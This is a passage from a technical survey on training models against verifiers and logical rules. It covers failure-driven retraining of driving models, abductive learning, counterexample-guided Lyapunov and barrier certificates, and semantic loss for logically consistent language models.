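Luo, Sheng and colleagues brought the method closer to real driving in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026). They reconstructed 140 scenes from recordings of real drives and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. A rule-based driver with full information about the scene supplied the correct response.

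After each round, the team measured how often the model failed at four difficulty levels, based on how little time remained before a collision when the pedestrian appeared. The team then divided the next round's training scenes among the levels in proportion to their failure rates, with a small minimum for each. If the rates were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for example, half of the 400 new scenes would come from the first level.

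After five rounds, the paths planned by the model AutoVLA avoided a collision 58% of the time, up from 26%, and those planned by another model, ReCogDrive, did so 77% of the time, up from 39%. With the same training budget, the method's collision rate was 10.1% lower than that of the best alternative tested, so any sensible training on such scenes would probably have produced much of the improvement. In a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five trials, up from one of five before retraining, which is encouraging, but five trials are too few to estimate its reliability.

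Other recent systems also update their targets as the model changes. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) generates labelled driving videos based on what a perception model currently gets wrong. *SPHINX* (2026) explains a driving model's failures, then uses that explanation to generate related scenes.

### When logic corrects the labels

In ReasonKGE, the reasoner only labels predictions as false. *Abductive learning* also uses logic to work out what the label should have been. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to facts that would explain it.

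*Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to read handwritten equations made of 0, 1, + and =. The training data showed whether each equation was correct but did not label the individual symbols. The program also had to discover the arithmetic rules that determined correctness, given that every equation has the form X + Y = Z and that calculation proceeds digit by digit.

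The untrained network might read every symbol in a correct equation as a 1, giving "1 1 1 1 1". This has no plus or equals sign, so it can't be a correct equation in any arithmetic. The program marks the second and fourth symbols as probably wrong, and the reasoner fills them in to get "1 + 1 = 1". It also adopts the rule that 1 + 1 gives 1, which could be right in this unknown arithmetic. The network then trains on the revised labels and reads the equations again. The program limits how many symbols it may change at a time, because otherwise the reasoner could choose labels that have nothing to do with the pictures.

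The method learned the hidden arithmetic and was more accurate than three types of neural network, especially on long equations. In another test, it judged whether any pieces on a chessboard attacked each other, with handwritten digits standing for the pieces. It was right about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary image network. The ordinary network had to learn how the pieces move from examples, whereas the abductive system was given the rules, so the comparison shows the value of those rules as well as of correcting labels. The NeurIPS review summary for *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019) noted the "toy-ish nature of the experiments". *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) has since applied the approach to scientific data, using it to revise predictions about genetic changes when those predictions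 conflict with a knowledge base.

#### Labels that fit the rules but are wrong

Often, several corrections satisfy the rules. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of a network that reads three digits as 3 + 5 = 7. Changing one digit could give 2 + 5 = 7, 3 + 4 = 7 or 3 + 5 = 8. The number of options grows quickly. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Curriculum Abductive Learning* that 87 possible pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 86.

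The program usually picks the option to which the network assigns the highest probability. If that option is wrong, training on it raises its probability further, which makes the program more likely to choose it again. Hu and colleagues reduce the number of options by introducing the rules in stages, starting with simple rules that involve only a few symbols. This improved accuracy and made training more stable, but it requires a way to select examples that contain only those symbols.

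In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) showed that wrong labels can persist. They arranged 24 pictures of cats and birds in groups of four and told the network only how many cats were in each group. 9,216 different labellings match all the counts. In all 96 training runs the network matched every count, but in 93 it mislabelled at least one picture.

The wrong labels can also become permanent. Changing one picture's label always breaks a count, so any two labellings that match all the counts differ in at least two pictures. To switch between them, the network must pass through a point where it assigns some picture equal probabilities of being a cat or a bird. Whatever labels the other pictures have, at most one of those two options can match the counts, so the network's probability of matching all the counts at that point is at most one half. Training keeps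 raising this probability, and once it exceeds one half, the network can no longer reach such a point and so can't switch labellings.

The proof assumes that training adjusts only the network's final layer, in small enough steps. In the experiments, the team changed the training algorithm after the probability passed one half. The labels stayed the same in all 288 attempts.

Training the whole network led to similar mistakes. Gao and Jiang trained on 1,024 pictures with two standard algorithms, SGD and Adam. When both matched every count, about 90 of their labels still typically differed. Each additional percentage point of mislabelled training pictures reduced accuracy on new pictures by about one point.

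A network may learn the wrong labels even when its training information determines every label. In another experiment, the network learned from the number of cats in each pair of pictures. A count of zero or two settles both labels, but a count of one fits the correct labels and the reversed labels equally well. Together, the counts allowed only the correct labelling. All 96 runs learned it when the one-cat pairs had 90% of the weight in training. When those pairs had 98%, 25 runs labelled every cat as a bird and every bird as a cat. This suggests giving substantial weight to evidence that settles individual labels, such as a few labels that people have checked.

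Another possible remedy, proposed in *EM-NeSy* (2026), is to spread the training signal over all the options in proportion to their probability instead of choosing one. But Gao and Jiang's fixed-feature experiments already used probabilities in this way, and the wrong labels still became permanent.

### Forgetting and overfitting to the failures

Retraining on failures shifts the training data towards unusual cases. The model may then get worse at tasks it used to handle well, which researchers call *forgetting*. It may also overfit to the failures by learning a crude response that works for them and applying it everywhere.

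Luo and colleagues normally paired each training scene that had a hidden pedestrian with an otherwise identical scene that had none. When they removed the scenes without pedestrians, the model overfitted. Its collision-free rate rose to 94%, but only because it braked indiscriminately, so measuring collisions alone would have favored the worse model. With those scenes included, the rate of unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3%.

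To limit forgetting, they mixed in the original driving data and some scenes from earlier rounds. They also rejected any version of the model whose error on the original task had risen by more than 10%. The models still learned a second skill less well after training on a first. AutoVLA stopped before the line at 90% of stop signs when it trained only for that task, but at 60% when it had first trained on hidden pedestrians. For ReCogDrive, the figures were 67% and 36%. Both models largely kept what they had learned about pedestrians.

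In the car-detection experiment, retraining didn't reduce the detectors' accuracy on the original test, and it stayed above 98%. After the first cycle, the retrained detectors had up to 82% precision on a set of first-cycle failures reserved for testing. After the third, precision on that set ranged from 71% to 84%, depending on how many new failures the team had added, even though the training data still included first-cycle failures. A team that tested only on the latest failures could miss a drop in precision on earlier ones.

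Protogeros and colleagues therefore rerun every earlier test after each repair, so that a fix for one feature cannot break another unnoticed. A second agent reads the repaired code and writes new tests to expose its weaknesses. In several runs, the code passed every existing test but failed some of the new ones. The agents continued until the code passed those too and the second agent had no more tests to suggest, though counterexamples could still have remained.

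## Training until a verifier finds no counterexample

The counterexample-guided loop suits control problems well because control engineers describe a machine with equations and often state its requirements as inequalities that a verifier can check.

### Proving that a system settles

Engineers often require a system to settle. For example, a drone knocked off balance should return to a steady hover. Simulations can test only some starting states, each for a limited time. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system settles, without having to trace its path.

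The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, *V*, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares *V* to stored energy. If the energy keeps falling and is lowest only at the resting point, the system must end up there.

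Suppose a system has two state variables, *x* and *y*, which change at these rates:

*x*′ = −*x* + 4*y*
*y*′ = −*y*

Here *y* shrinks steadily, but while it is positive it pushes *x* upwards. A learner tries to prove that the system settles at (0, 0) with a function of the form *V* = *x*² + *cy*², where it can choose any positive *c*. The rate at which *V* changes is

*V*′ = 2*x* · *x*′ + 2*cy* · *y*′ = −2*x*² + 8*xy* − 2*cy*²

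The verifier looks for a state other than (0, 0) where *V*′ is not negative.

1. The learner tries *c* = 1, which makes *V* the squared distance from the resting point. The verifier returns (1, 1), where *V* rises at a rate of 4. At that state *V*′ = 6 − 2*c*, so *c* must exceed 3.
2. The learner tries *c* = 3.5. The verifier returns (2, 1), where *V*′ = 8 − 2*c* = 1, so *c* must exceed 4.
3. The learner tries *c* = 5. Now *V*′ = −2(*x* − 2*y*)² − 2*y*², which is negative everywhere except at (0, 0). There is no counterexample, so the system settles from every starting state.

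The system was stable all along. The counterexamples exposed faults in the attempted proofs, and each one ruled out a range of values for *c*.

### From one number to a network

The system still settles if 4*y* in the first equation becomes *xy*, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that it then has no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole plane. For systems like this, engineers can use a neural network as *V*, so the learner adjusts many weights instead of one number.

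In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using counterexamples from an SMT solver. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 controller might not hold the system still at the intended resting point, which makes the guarantee unsound. FOSSIL, a tool that Abate and others released in 2021 and extended in 2024, runs the same kind of loop between training and checking for several types of proof.

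Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, describe a recent version for systems whose controller is already fixed. It trains *V* on sampled states *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with this loss:

loss = *V*(0)² + average of φ(−*V*(*x*ᵢ)) + 1.5 × average of φ(*V*′(*x*ᵢ))

The three terms penalise a nonzero *V* at the resting point, negative *V* elsewhere, and any rise in *V*. The function φ(*z*) = ln(1 + e⁸ᶻ)/8 is a smooth version of max(0, *z*). It stays slightly above zero when a state barely meets a condition, so training keeps improving such states.

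The verifier then has to check the states between the samples. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions, and *V* is linear within each one. Its lowest value in a region is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that *V* is positive. The slope of *V* is also constant within a region, so when the verifier uses branch and bound to check that *V* falls, it only has to bound the system's own equations.

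#### How many counterexamples to return

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, but Hyperlyve returns one from every region that fails. In an early round on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model from weather research, it found its first counterexample in about 2 seconds and 221 in 12 seconds. Before training, the program replaces each state where *V* rises with a nearby one where the violation is worst. It also keeps the counterexamples from earlier rounds and adds a fresh sample each round.

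Yarbrough and colleagues argue that many counterexamples make each round of training more useful. That is plausible, but they didn't test the loop with only one counterexample per round. The verifier's speed matters most in late rounds, when failures are rare. On a nearly correct function for a robot arm, Hyperlyve found the one remaining faulty region in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck timed out after an hour.

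#### When to stop

The loop stops when the verifier finds no counterexample in any region, but the verifier has to leave out a tiny area around the resting point. *V*′ is zero at that point, and rounding makes it impossible to confirm that *V*′ is negative right beside the point. Hyperlyve leaves out states within 10⁻⁶ of the resting point in every variable, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL. Strictly, such a check shows only that the system gets that close to the resting point.

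*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes this gap with a formula that proves *V* falls throughout a small ball around the resting point. An SMT solver checks the states outside the ball, and its checks are most likely to fail near the ball's edge.

The times below are for the whole loop, with a limit of one hour. Each system was tested on a box, meaning a stated range for every variable.

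| System | State variables | Hyperlyve | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*′ = −*x* + *xy*, *y*′ = −*y*, small box | 2 | 8 s | 12 s |
| The same system, larger box | 2 | 19 s | timed out |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 11 s | 703 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 43 s | timed out |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,194 s | timed out |
| Epidemic in 3 linked populations | 3 | 7 s | 3 s |
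| Epidemic in 10 linked populations | 10 | 77 s | timed out |

FOSSIL used polynomials in this test, and could succeed on the small box because the 2011 theorem rules out only a polynomial that works over the whole plane. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the four-variable robot arm took about 40 times as long as the ten-variable epidemic. The paper's reported speed-up of more than 150 times applies only to listing the regions of one network, compared with the slower of two rival tools.

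Yarbrough and colleagues describe the entire box as certified, which overstates what their tests prove. In the first system in the table, the small box runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. At (10, 10), *x* increases at a rate of 90, so the system immediately leaves the box, and the verifier hasn't checked what *V* does outside it. The tests guarantee settling only from states where *V* is below a limit low enough that all such states lie inside the box. The system can't leave that smaller set, because *V* would have to rise.

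### Giving the loop a good start

Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together is harder. If the initial controller is poor, counterexamples pile up faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues therefore first get the controller to work approximately and estimate its *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system settles.

This stage trains *V* to approximate the system's distance from rest, added up over all future time and mapped into the range from 0 to 1. The result is below 1 for states that settle and 1 for states that never do. Simulating a hundredth of a second can be enough for training, because the network's own value at the end of the simulation estimates the rest of the total.

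The program trains on a mixture of states inside the estimated region and states where *V* is close to 1. It starts with a small box and periodically enlarges it to include the farthest states reached by simulated paths that settle, because a fixed box would limit the size of the region the method could find. The second stage begins only after this, and it searches for counterexamples and trains on them.

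The team tested the value of each stage on a cart that balances a pole (four state variables) and a drone that moves in a vertical plane (six). Without the first stage, every run failed, even when judged only by simulated paths. With only the first stage, all the simulated paths settled, but a falsifier still found counterexamples. With both stages, the falsifier found no counterexamples in any run, and the verifier verified every cart run.

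Proofs took much longer as the number of variables grew. α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds on two-variable systems, while dReal, an older SMT solver, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The cart took 21 hours. The drone took 58 hours, and the proof showed only that the system never leaves a certain set of states, not that it settles. A drone with 12 variables settled in all of more than a million simulated runs, so its controller may well work, but this *V* does not prove it because the falsifier often still found states where *V* rose.

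### Barrier certificates

Sometimes a system must never reach an unsafe state, whether or not it settles. A *barrier certificate* is a function *B* that proves this. It must be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and falling wherever it equals zero. For the system to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, *B* would have to rise through zero, which the last condition rules out.

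The Lyapunov function from the worked example also gives a barrier certificate. Suppose the system starts with *x* and *y* both between −1 and 1, and any state with *x* at 3 or above is unsafe. Let *B* = *x*² + 5*y*² − 6. *B* is at most 0 at the starting states and at least 3 at the unsafe ones. As the system moves, *B* falls everywhere except at (0, 0), where it equals −6, so the system never reaches *x* = 3.

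*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to be *B* without a separate verifier. The program bounds the network's output over whole sets of states. The loss adds a penalty when the lower bound for the unsafe states is not above zero, when the upper bound for the starting states is above zero, or when *B* might rise anywhere along the line where it equals zero. Because the bounds cover every state in these sets, a loss of zero proves that the network is a valid *B*. The line moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to enclose it again at each training step.

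The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with two to nine variables. FOSSIL needed between 1 and 17 cycles of training and verification on average, depending on the system. The new method has no such cycles but needed between 16 and about 3,200 passes of training, so the team calls a direct comparison "ill-defined". Running time is a fairer measure, and the new method was faster on nine of the 13 systems. It took 1.0 second on an eight-variable system, where FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds, but 19 seconds on a two-variable system with an exponential term, where FOSSIL took 0.1. The perfect success rate depended on choosing suitable networks and settings. On the system with the exponential term, other choices succeeded in between 0 and 90% of runs.

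### Correct but too hard to verify

A Lyapunov function can be correct and still be too hard to verify. In the worked example, any *c* above 4 is valid. At (2, 1), *V* falls at a rate of 2 when *c* = 5 but only 0.02 when *c* = 4.01, so the verifier needs far more precise bounds to rule out a rise when *c* = 4.01. With interval arithmetic, a box centred on (2, 1) can extend about 0.04 in each direction when *c* = 5, but only about 0.0004 when *c* = 4.01. Checking the function with *c* = 4.01 therefore takes many more boxes.

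Training on counterexamples does little to help, because it only requires individual states to pass. *Certified training* puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the range of states into boxes and compute an upper bound on how badly any state in each box could break the condition. The loss penalises every bound that isn't safely below zero. The bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to lower them (α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues). After each pass, the program halves the boxes for which it can't yet prove the condition. It also searches for the worst state in each box and penalises that state directly, which removes most real counterexamples early.

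Training could reach zero loss without producing a useful result. The method requires *V* to fall only at states where *V* is below a set limit, which form the region where the system is claimed to settle. A network could therefore make *V* large almost everywhere, leaving almost no states to check. Shi and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty when too few randomly chosen states have *V* below the limit.

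They compared their method with earlier counterexample-guided training on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the proved region was 16 times larger. In a harder version, where the controller receives only sensor readings and has to estimate the drone's state, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger. That region still filled only about 0.1% of the box the team set out to cover.

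Part of the saving came from giving the verifier the boxes already split during training. Without them, the first check took 144 seconds, and the harder one had not finished after 12 hours. Training the harder version took 2 hours and ended with about 20 million boxes, 94% of them proved. The verifier then had to split the rest much further.

### When the loop does not end

Even in the worked example, the training loop can run forever. Suppose the learner raises *c* just enough to fix the latest counterexample, and the verifier returns (1, 1), then (1.5, 1), then (1.75, 1), halving the distance to (2, 1) each time. These states require *c* to exceed 3, 3.75 and 3.9375. The requirements approach 4 without reaching it, so every new candidate fails.

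One remedy is to require a margin, as *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does for systems that switch between several sets of equations. If the learner has to make *V*′ no higher than −0.2 at each counterexample, the third counterexample moves *c* to 4.0375, which is valid. But a margin doesn't guarantee success for a neural network, because fixing one state can make *V* rise at another.

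The property may also be impossible to achieve. If the second equation were *y*′ = *y*, then *y* would grow without limit, and *V* would rise at (0, 1) for every positive *c*. In this small example, it is easy to see that no choice of *c* will work. With a neural network, the engineer sees only that the verifier keeps finding counterexamples, which could mean that the system is unstable, the network is too small or the training is poor.

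A single check can also take too long. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) warns that verification can become impossible in practice when a system has enough state variables. The ten-variable epidemic model shows that some larger systems can be verified, but its equations include no controller and are much simpler than a drone's.

Finally, the proof applies to the real system only if the equations describe it accurately. Suppose an engineer measured the influence of *y* on *x* as 4, but it is really 5. With *c* = 5, *V* rises at a rate of 2 at (2, 1). This real system still settles, but the proof no longer applies to it, and a similar error in another system could hide an instability. Abate notes that engineers often know a system's parameters only imprecisely. The work on robust Lyapunov functions partly addresses this by proving that the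 system stays under control for every disturbance up to a stated size, but someone still has to establish that real disturbances don't exceed that size.

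## Putting the rules into the training loss

Engineers can put logical rules about beliefs into the loss, the number that training minimizes, much as certified training does with a verifier's bounds. The model then learns from the rules directly, so engineers don't have to collect violations and turn them into corrected examples first.

### Semantic loss

A set of yes/no answers either obeys a rule or breaks it, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the model's weights change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, build one from the model's probabilities. Their *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

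*L* = −ln Σₓ Πᵢ *q*ᵢ(*x*)

The sum covers every assignment *x* of truth values that satisfies the rule. The factor *q*ᵢ(*x*) is *p*ᵢ, the model's probability for statement *i*, if *x* makes that statement true, and 1 − *p*ᵢ otherwise. Multiplying these factors assumes the statements are independent.

Take the rule "no bird is a fish" and a model that gives "a swallow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" 0.6. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

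- bird and not fish: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36;
- fish and not bird: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06;
- neither: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

If *b* and *f* are the probabilities of "bird" and "fish", the rule holds with probability 1 − *bf* = 0.46, so the loss is −ln(1 − *bf*) = 0.78. Its derivatives are *f*/(1 − *bf*) = 1.30 with respect to *b* and *b*/(1 − *bf*) = 1.96 with respect to *f*. Both are positive, so training lowers both probabilities, including that of the true belief.

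"Fish" falls faster because the model is less sure of it. If training adjusts the score behind each probability separately and in small steps, "bird" drops to about 0.78 by the time "fish" reaches 0.01. The loss has no information about swallows, so if the two confidences were swapped, it would push the true belief toward zero in the same way.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) removes this ambiguity by adding a known fact to the rule. If the fact is that a swallow is a bird, only the first of the three assignments remains. The loss becomes −ln 0.36 = 1.02, with derivatives of −1.11 for "bird" and 2.5 for "fish", so training now raises the probability of the true belief and lowers that of the false one. The fact "a swallow is not a fish" helps less. It already satisfies the rule, so adding it lowers the probability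 of "fish" but has no effect on "bird".

Adding the first fact makes the loss −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4, the ordinary training loss for two labelled statements. A reasoner could have had the same effect by deducing the second label and adding it to the training data.

Without such facts, a model can reduce the loss to zero by denying everything. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training language models to be consistent, but recommend combining this with a loss on true data to prevent such trivial solutions. Xu and colleagues likewise add semantic loss, multiplied by a weight the engineer chooses, to the usual loss.

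In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a small network had to mark the edges of the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid. Without semantic loss, it got 86% of the individual edges right, but only 7% of its outputs formed a path. Training with a semantic loss for the rule that the edges must form a path raised that share to 70%, and the share of exactly correct answers from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, to 83%.

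The loss also lets a network learn from unlabelled data. A network trained on only 100 labelled handwritten digits recognised 78.5% of new ones. Training it on thousands of unlabelled pictures as well, with the rule that each shows exactly one digit, raised this to 98.4%. An older method that only pushes the network towards confident answers reached 96.3%, so that push accounts for most of the gain.

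### What independence rules out

Suppose the evidence shows that an animal is either a bird or a fish, with equal probability, and never both. A model that treats the two statements as independent can't represent this. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives "both" a probability of 0.25.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study a rule of the same form, that a traffic light is never red and green at once. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives one of the colours a probability of zero, so training pushes the model to choose even when it has no evidence. They prove a similar result for rules in general.

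Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the problem comes from training only on examples that obey the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. The networks learned to classify the individual lights almost perfectly when trained on both kinds of pair, but classified every light as off when trained only on pairs that obeyed the rule.

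This remedy isn't available for a true rule about the world, because no animal is both a bird and a fish. Labelled facts are needed instead. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) then proved that independent models can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of statements. The two results are compatible, because good labels can lead an independent model to the right answers, but the model may be unable to represent the uncertainty that remains when the labels leave a question open.

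### Making the sum affordable

A rule about *n* statements has up to 2ⁿ satisfying assignments, and adding up their probabilities is *#P-hard* ("sharp-P-hard"), meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any logical formula. A counter has to account for every satisfying assignment, whereas a SAT solver can stop at the first one it finds.

Calculating each rule's probability separately and multiplying the results is quick but wrong, because the rules share statements. For the swallow, with "gills" at 0.7, the three rules hold with probabilities of 0.46, 0.82 and 0.37. Their product is 0.14, but the probability that all three hold is 0.19.

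A compiler avoids this error by rewriting the rules as a *circuit*, a network of "and" and "or" steps. For the swallow, the rewritten rules allow two cases:

- it is a bird, and it is not a fish and has no gills;
- it is not a bird, and either it has gills, or it has no gills and is not a fish.

The alternatives joined by "or" never overlap, so their probabilities add. The parts joined by "and" share no statements, so their probabilities multiply:

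0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.19

A second, backward pass through the circuit gives the derivatives. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For the rule that exactly one of *n* classes is correct, the circuit reduces the work from about *n*² steps to about *n*. Some rules still produce very large circuits, but rules about a few beliefs take little compute.

### LoCo-LMs

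*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) used semantic loss to train language models called LoCo-LMs. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. The training data, from BeliefBank, consisted of facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and rules that connect them. The test covered 85 other animals and plants.

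#### Comparison with a solver

The first experiment used a version of Macaw with 770 million parameters and compared the new method with ConCoRD, which uses a MaxSAT solver to correct Macaw's answers. The models were trained on facts that appear as conditions in the rules, and were also tested on facts that appear only as conclusions.

| Method | F1 on facts | Implications obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 0.81 | 0.83 |
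| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The comparison with ConCoRD is uneven. The trained model learned from BeliefBank's own rules, which also produced many of the test's answers, while ConCoRD had to use a general-purpose model to infer relations between statements.

Ordinary fine-tuning did so badly because about 90% of the training facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. It did much better once the training data included some of the conclusions. With a random 10% of all the facts, it reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.89 for semantic loss, though semantic loss was still more consistent (0.93 against 0.90). With 75% of the facts, the two methods were equally consistent. The rules are therefore most useful when labelled facts are scarce.

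#### Which rules the model learned

The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model that Meta released in 2023. Calanzone and colleagues tested three kinds of rule. Negation requires the model to give opposite answers to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Under implication, a model that labels "an albatross is a bird" true must also label "an albatross is an animal" true. Under reverse implication, a model that labels "an albatross is not an animal" true must also label "an albatross is not a bird" true.

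The table shows F1 on facts and the share of each kind of rule that the model's own answers satisfied. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Llama 2 model | Facts | Negation | Implication | Reverse | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, as released | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 52 |
| 70B, as released | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 45 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 117 |
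| 7B, negation loss | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 62 |
| 7B, implication loss | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 67 |
| 7B, both losses | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62 |

The model trained only on implications did almost perfectly on them, but in 99% of cases it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Training on both rules gave the best balance but somewhat reduced factual accuracy. It also improved reverse implication, which follows from the two rules but which the loss did not include separately.

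The 0.48 for the negation loss is an average over four ways of wording the answers. The model obeyed the rule in 92% of cases when it had to answer "true" or "false", and in all cases with "yes" or "no". With "correct" or "incorrect" and with "right" or "wrong", it obeyed the rule in at most 1% of cases. Training had alternated between two answer formats, probably the first two, so the model had learned the rule only for particular words. The model trained on both rules did much better overall, scoring between 76% and 91% on each of the four wordings.

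Training on both rules harmed fluency somewhat, raising the model's perplexity by 19%, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training does not harm fluency. Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled perplexity, but it is a weak baseline because it also made the model less accurate on facts, even though the model was trained on facts.

#### Transfer to other subjects

To test whether properties carry over from a class to its members, the team trained Llama 2 on six general concepts from ConceptNet, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on 432 specific ones. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency with implications from 0.63 to 0.80, while consistency with reverse implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test included only properties that the specific concept shares with the general one, so it would not have penalized a model that applied every general property to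 specific concepts and wrongly concluded, for example, that penguins fly.

The team also tested the BeliefBank-trained models on chains of scientific reasoning from EntailmentBank, a collection of step-by-step explanations. The implication-trained model was 98% consistent at every depth, while the original model fell from 87% on the shortest chains to 63% on the longest. But every statement in this test is true, so a model that labels everything true gets a perfect score. The implication-trained model answered "yes" to 97% of the statements in one format and "true" to 93% in the other. The model trained on both rules was about 68% consistent at every depth, worse than the original on short chains but better on long ones.

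### Longer outputs

A yes/no answer is a single word, so its probability is easy to read off. In a longer output, each word's probability depends on the words before it, so the probability that a particular word appears in tenth place depends on every possible combination of the first nine. Calculating such a probability is #P-hard even without a complicated rule, as Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*.

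Their method applies the rule only near outputs that the model actually produces:

1. The model generates one output.
2. For each position, the program tries every alternative while keeping the rest of the output fixed, and asks the model how likely each version is.
3. It treats the resulting probabilities as independent and feeds them into the rule's circuit.

For a sudoku, with 81 cells and nine digits, step 2 requires scoring 729 grids. On puzzles with ten empty cells, the loss raised a small network's solve rate from 22.4% to 28.2%. An ordinary constraint solver would solve all of these puzzles, so the loss is useful for tasks that only a learned model can do.

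Writing text is such a task. Ahmed and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a rule banning a list of slurs and profanities. They gave the model nearly 100,000 prompts, had it write 25 continuations of each, and counted the prompts for which an automatic classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. The original model produced toxic text for 34% of prompts. Fine-tuning it on its own non-toxic text cut this to 14%, and adding the loss cut it to 10%, with slightly better perplexity than fine-tuning alone. Blocking the listed words in the original model only cut the rate to 28%, so the training must have reduced toxic text that contains none of those words.

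### How much a rule can teach

Richardson and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary language-model training is a special case of semantic loss. A training text of *n* words corresponds to the rule that *n* predictions are all correct. Only one of the 2ⁿ assignments of true and false to those predictions satisfies this rule, so it carries *n* bits of information. The rule "not both a bird and a fish" excludes one assignment out of four, so it carries only about 0.4 bits. Richardson and colleagues suggest that rules like this one are unlikely to replace ordinary training, but may help identify which examples are worth training on.

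Their formula for the gradient doesn't support this. One factor in it grows with the rule's informativeness, but another shrinks by the same proportion, so the two cancel. The size of each training step depends only on how probable the model makes the rule and how quickly that probability changes with the weights.

They did not train any models with these losses, but their measurements suggest a risk in doing so. They tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and counted how often each satisfied a rule better than chance. On simple implications, the rate fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma model to 45% for the largest. The larger models gave specific endings, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", a higher probability than general ones, such as "a golden retriever is a mammal". That is a contradiction if the probabilities are degrees of belief, but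 it may only reflect that people usually call a golden retriever a dog. Training on a loss applied to such probabilities could make a model write less naturally without making its beliefs more consistent.

### No solver, but no guarantee

A model trained with semantic loss needs no solver when it answers. In the Macaw experiment, the trained model took 2,405 seconds to answer the questions, and Macaw with ConCoRD took 3,669. Training also stores the correction in the model's weights, which a solver leaves unchanged.

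However, a low average loss doesn't guarantee that any particular answers are consistent. Even the Llama 2 model trained on both rules broke the negation rule for 18% of statements. Engineers can still run a solver on the trained model's answers, as Calanzone and colleagues suggest.

A stronger alternative is to build the rule into the network's last layer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with semantic loss, using rules that language models translated from plain descriptions. The layer gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and scales up the others. For the swallow, the probability of "bird and not fish" rises from 0.36 to 0.36/0.46 = 0.78, and "both" becomes impossible. The layer guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but the network must produce all the related answers together, which a language model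 answering separate questions doesn't do.

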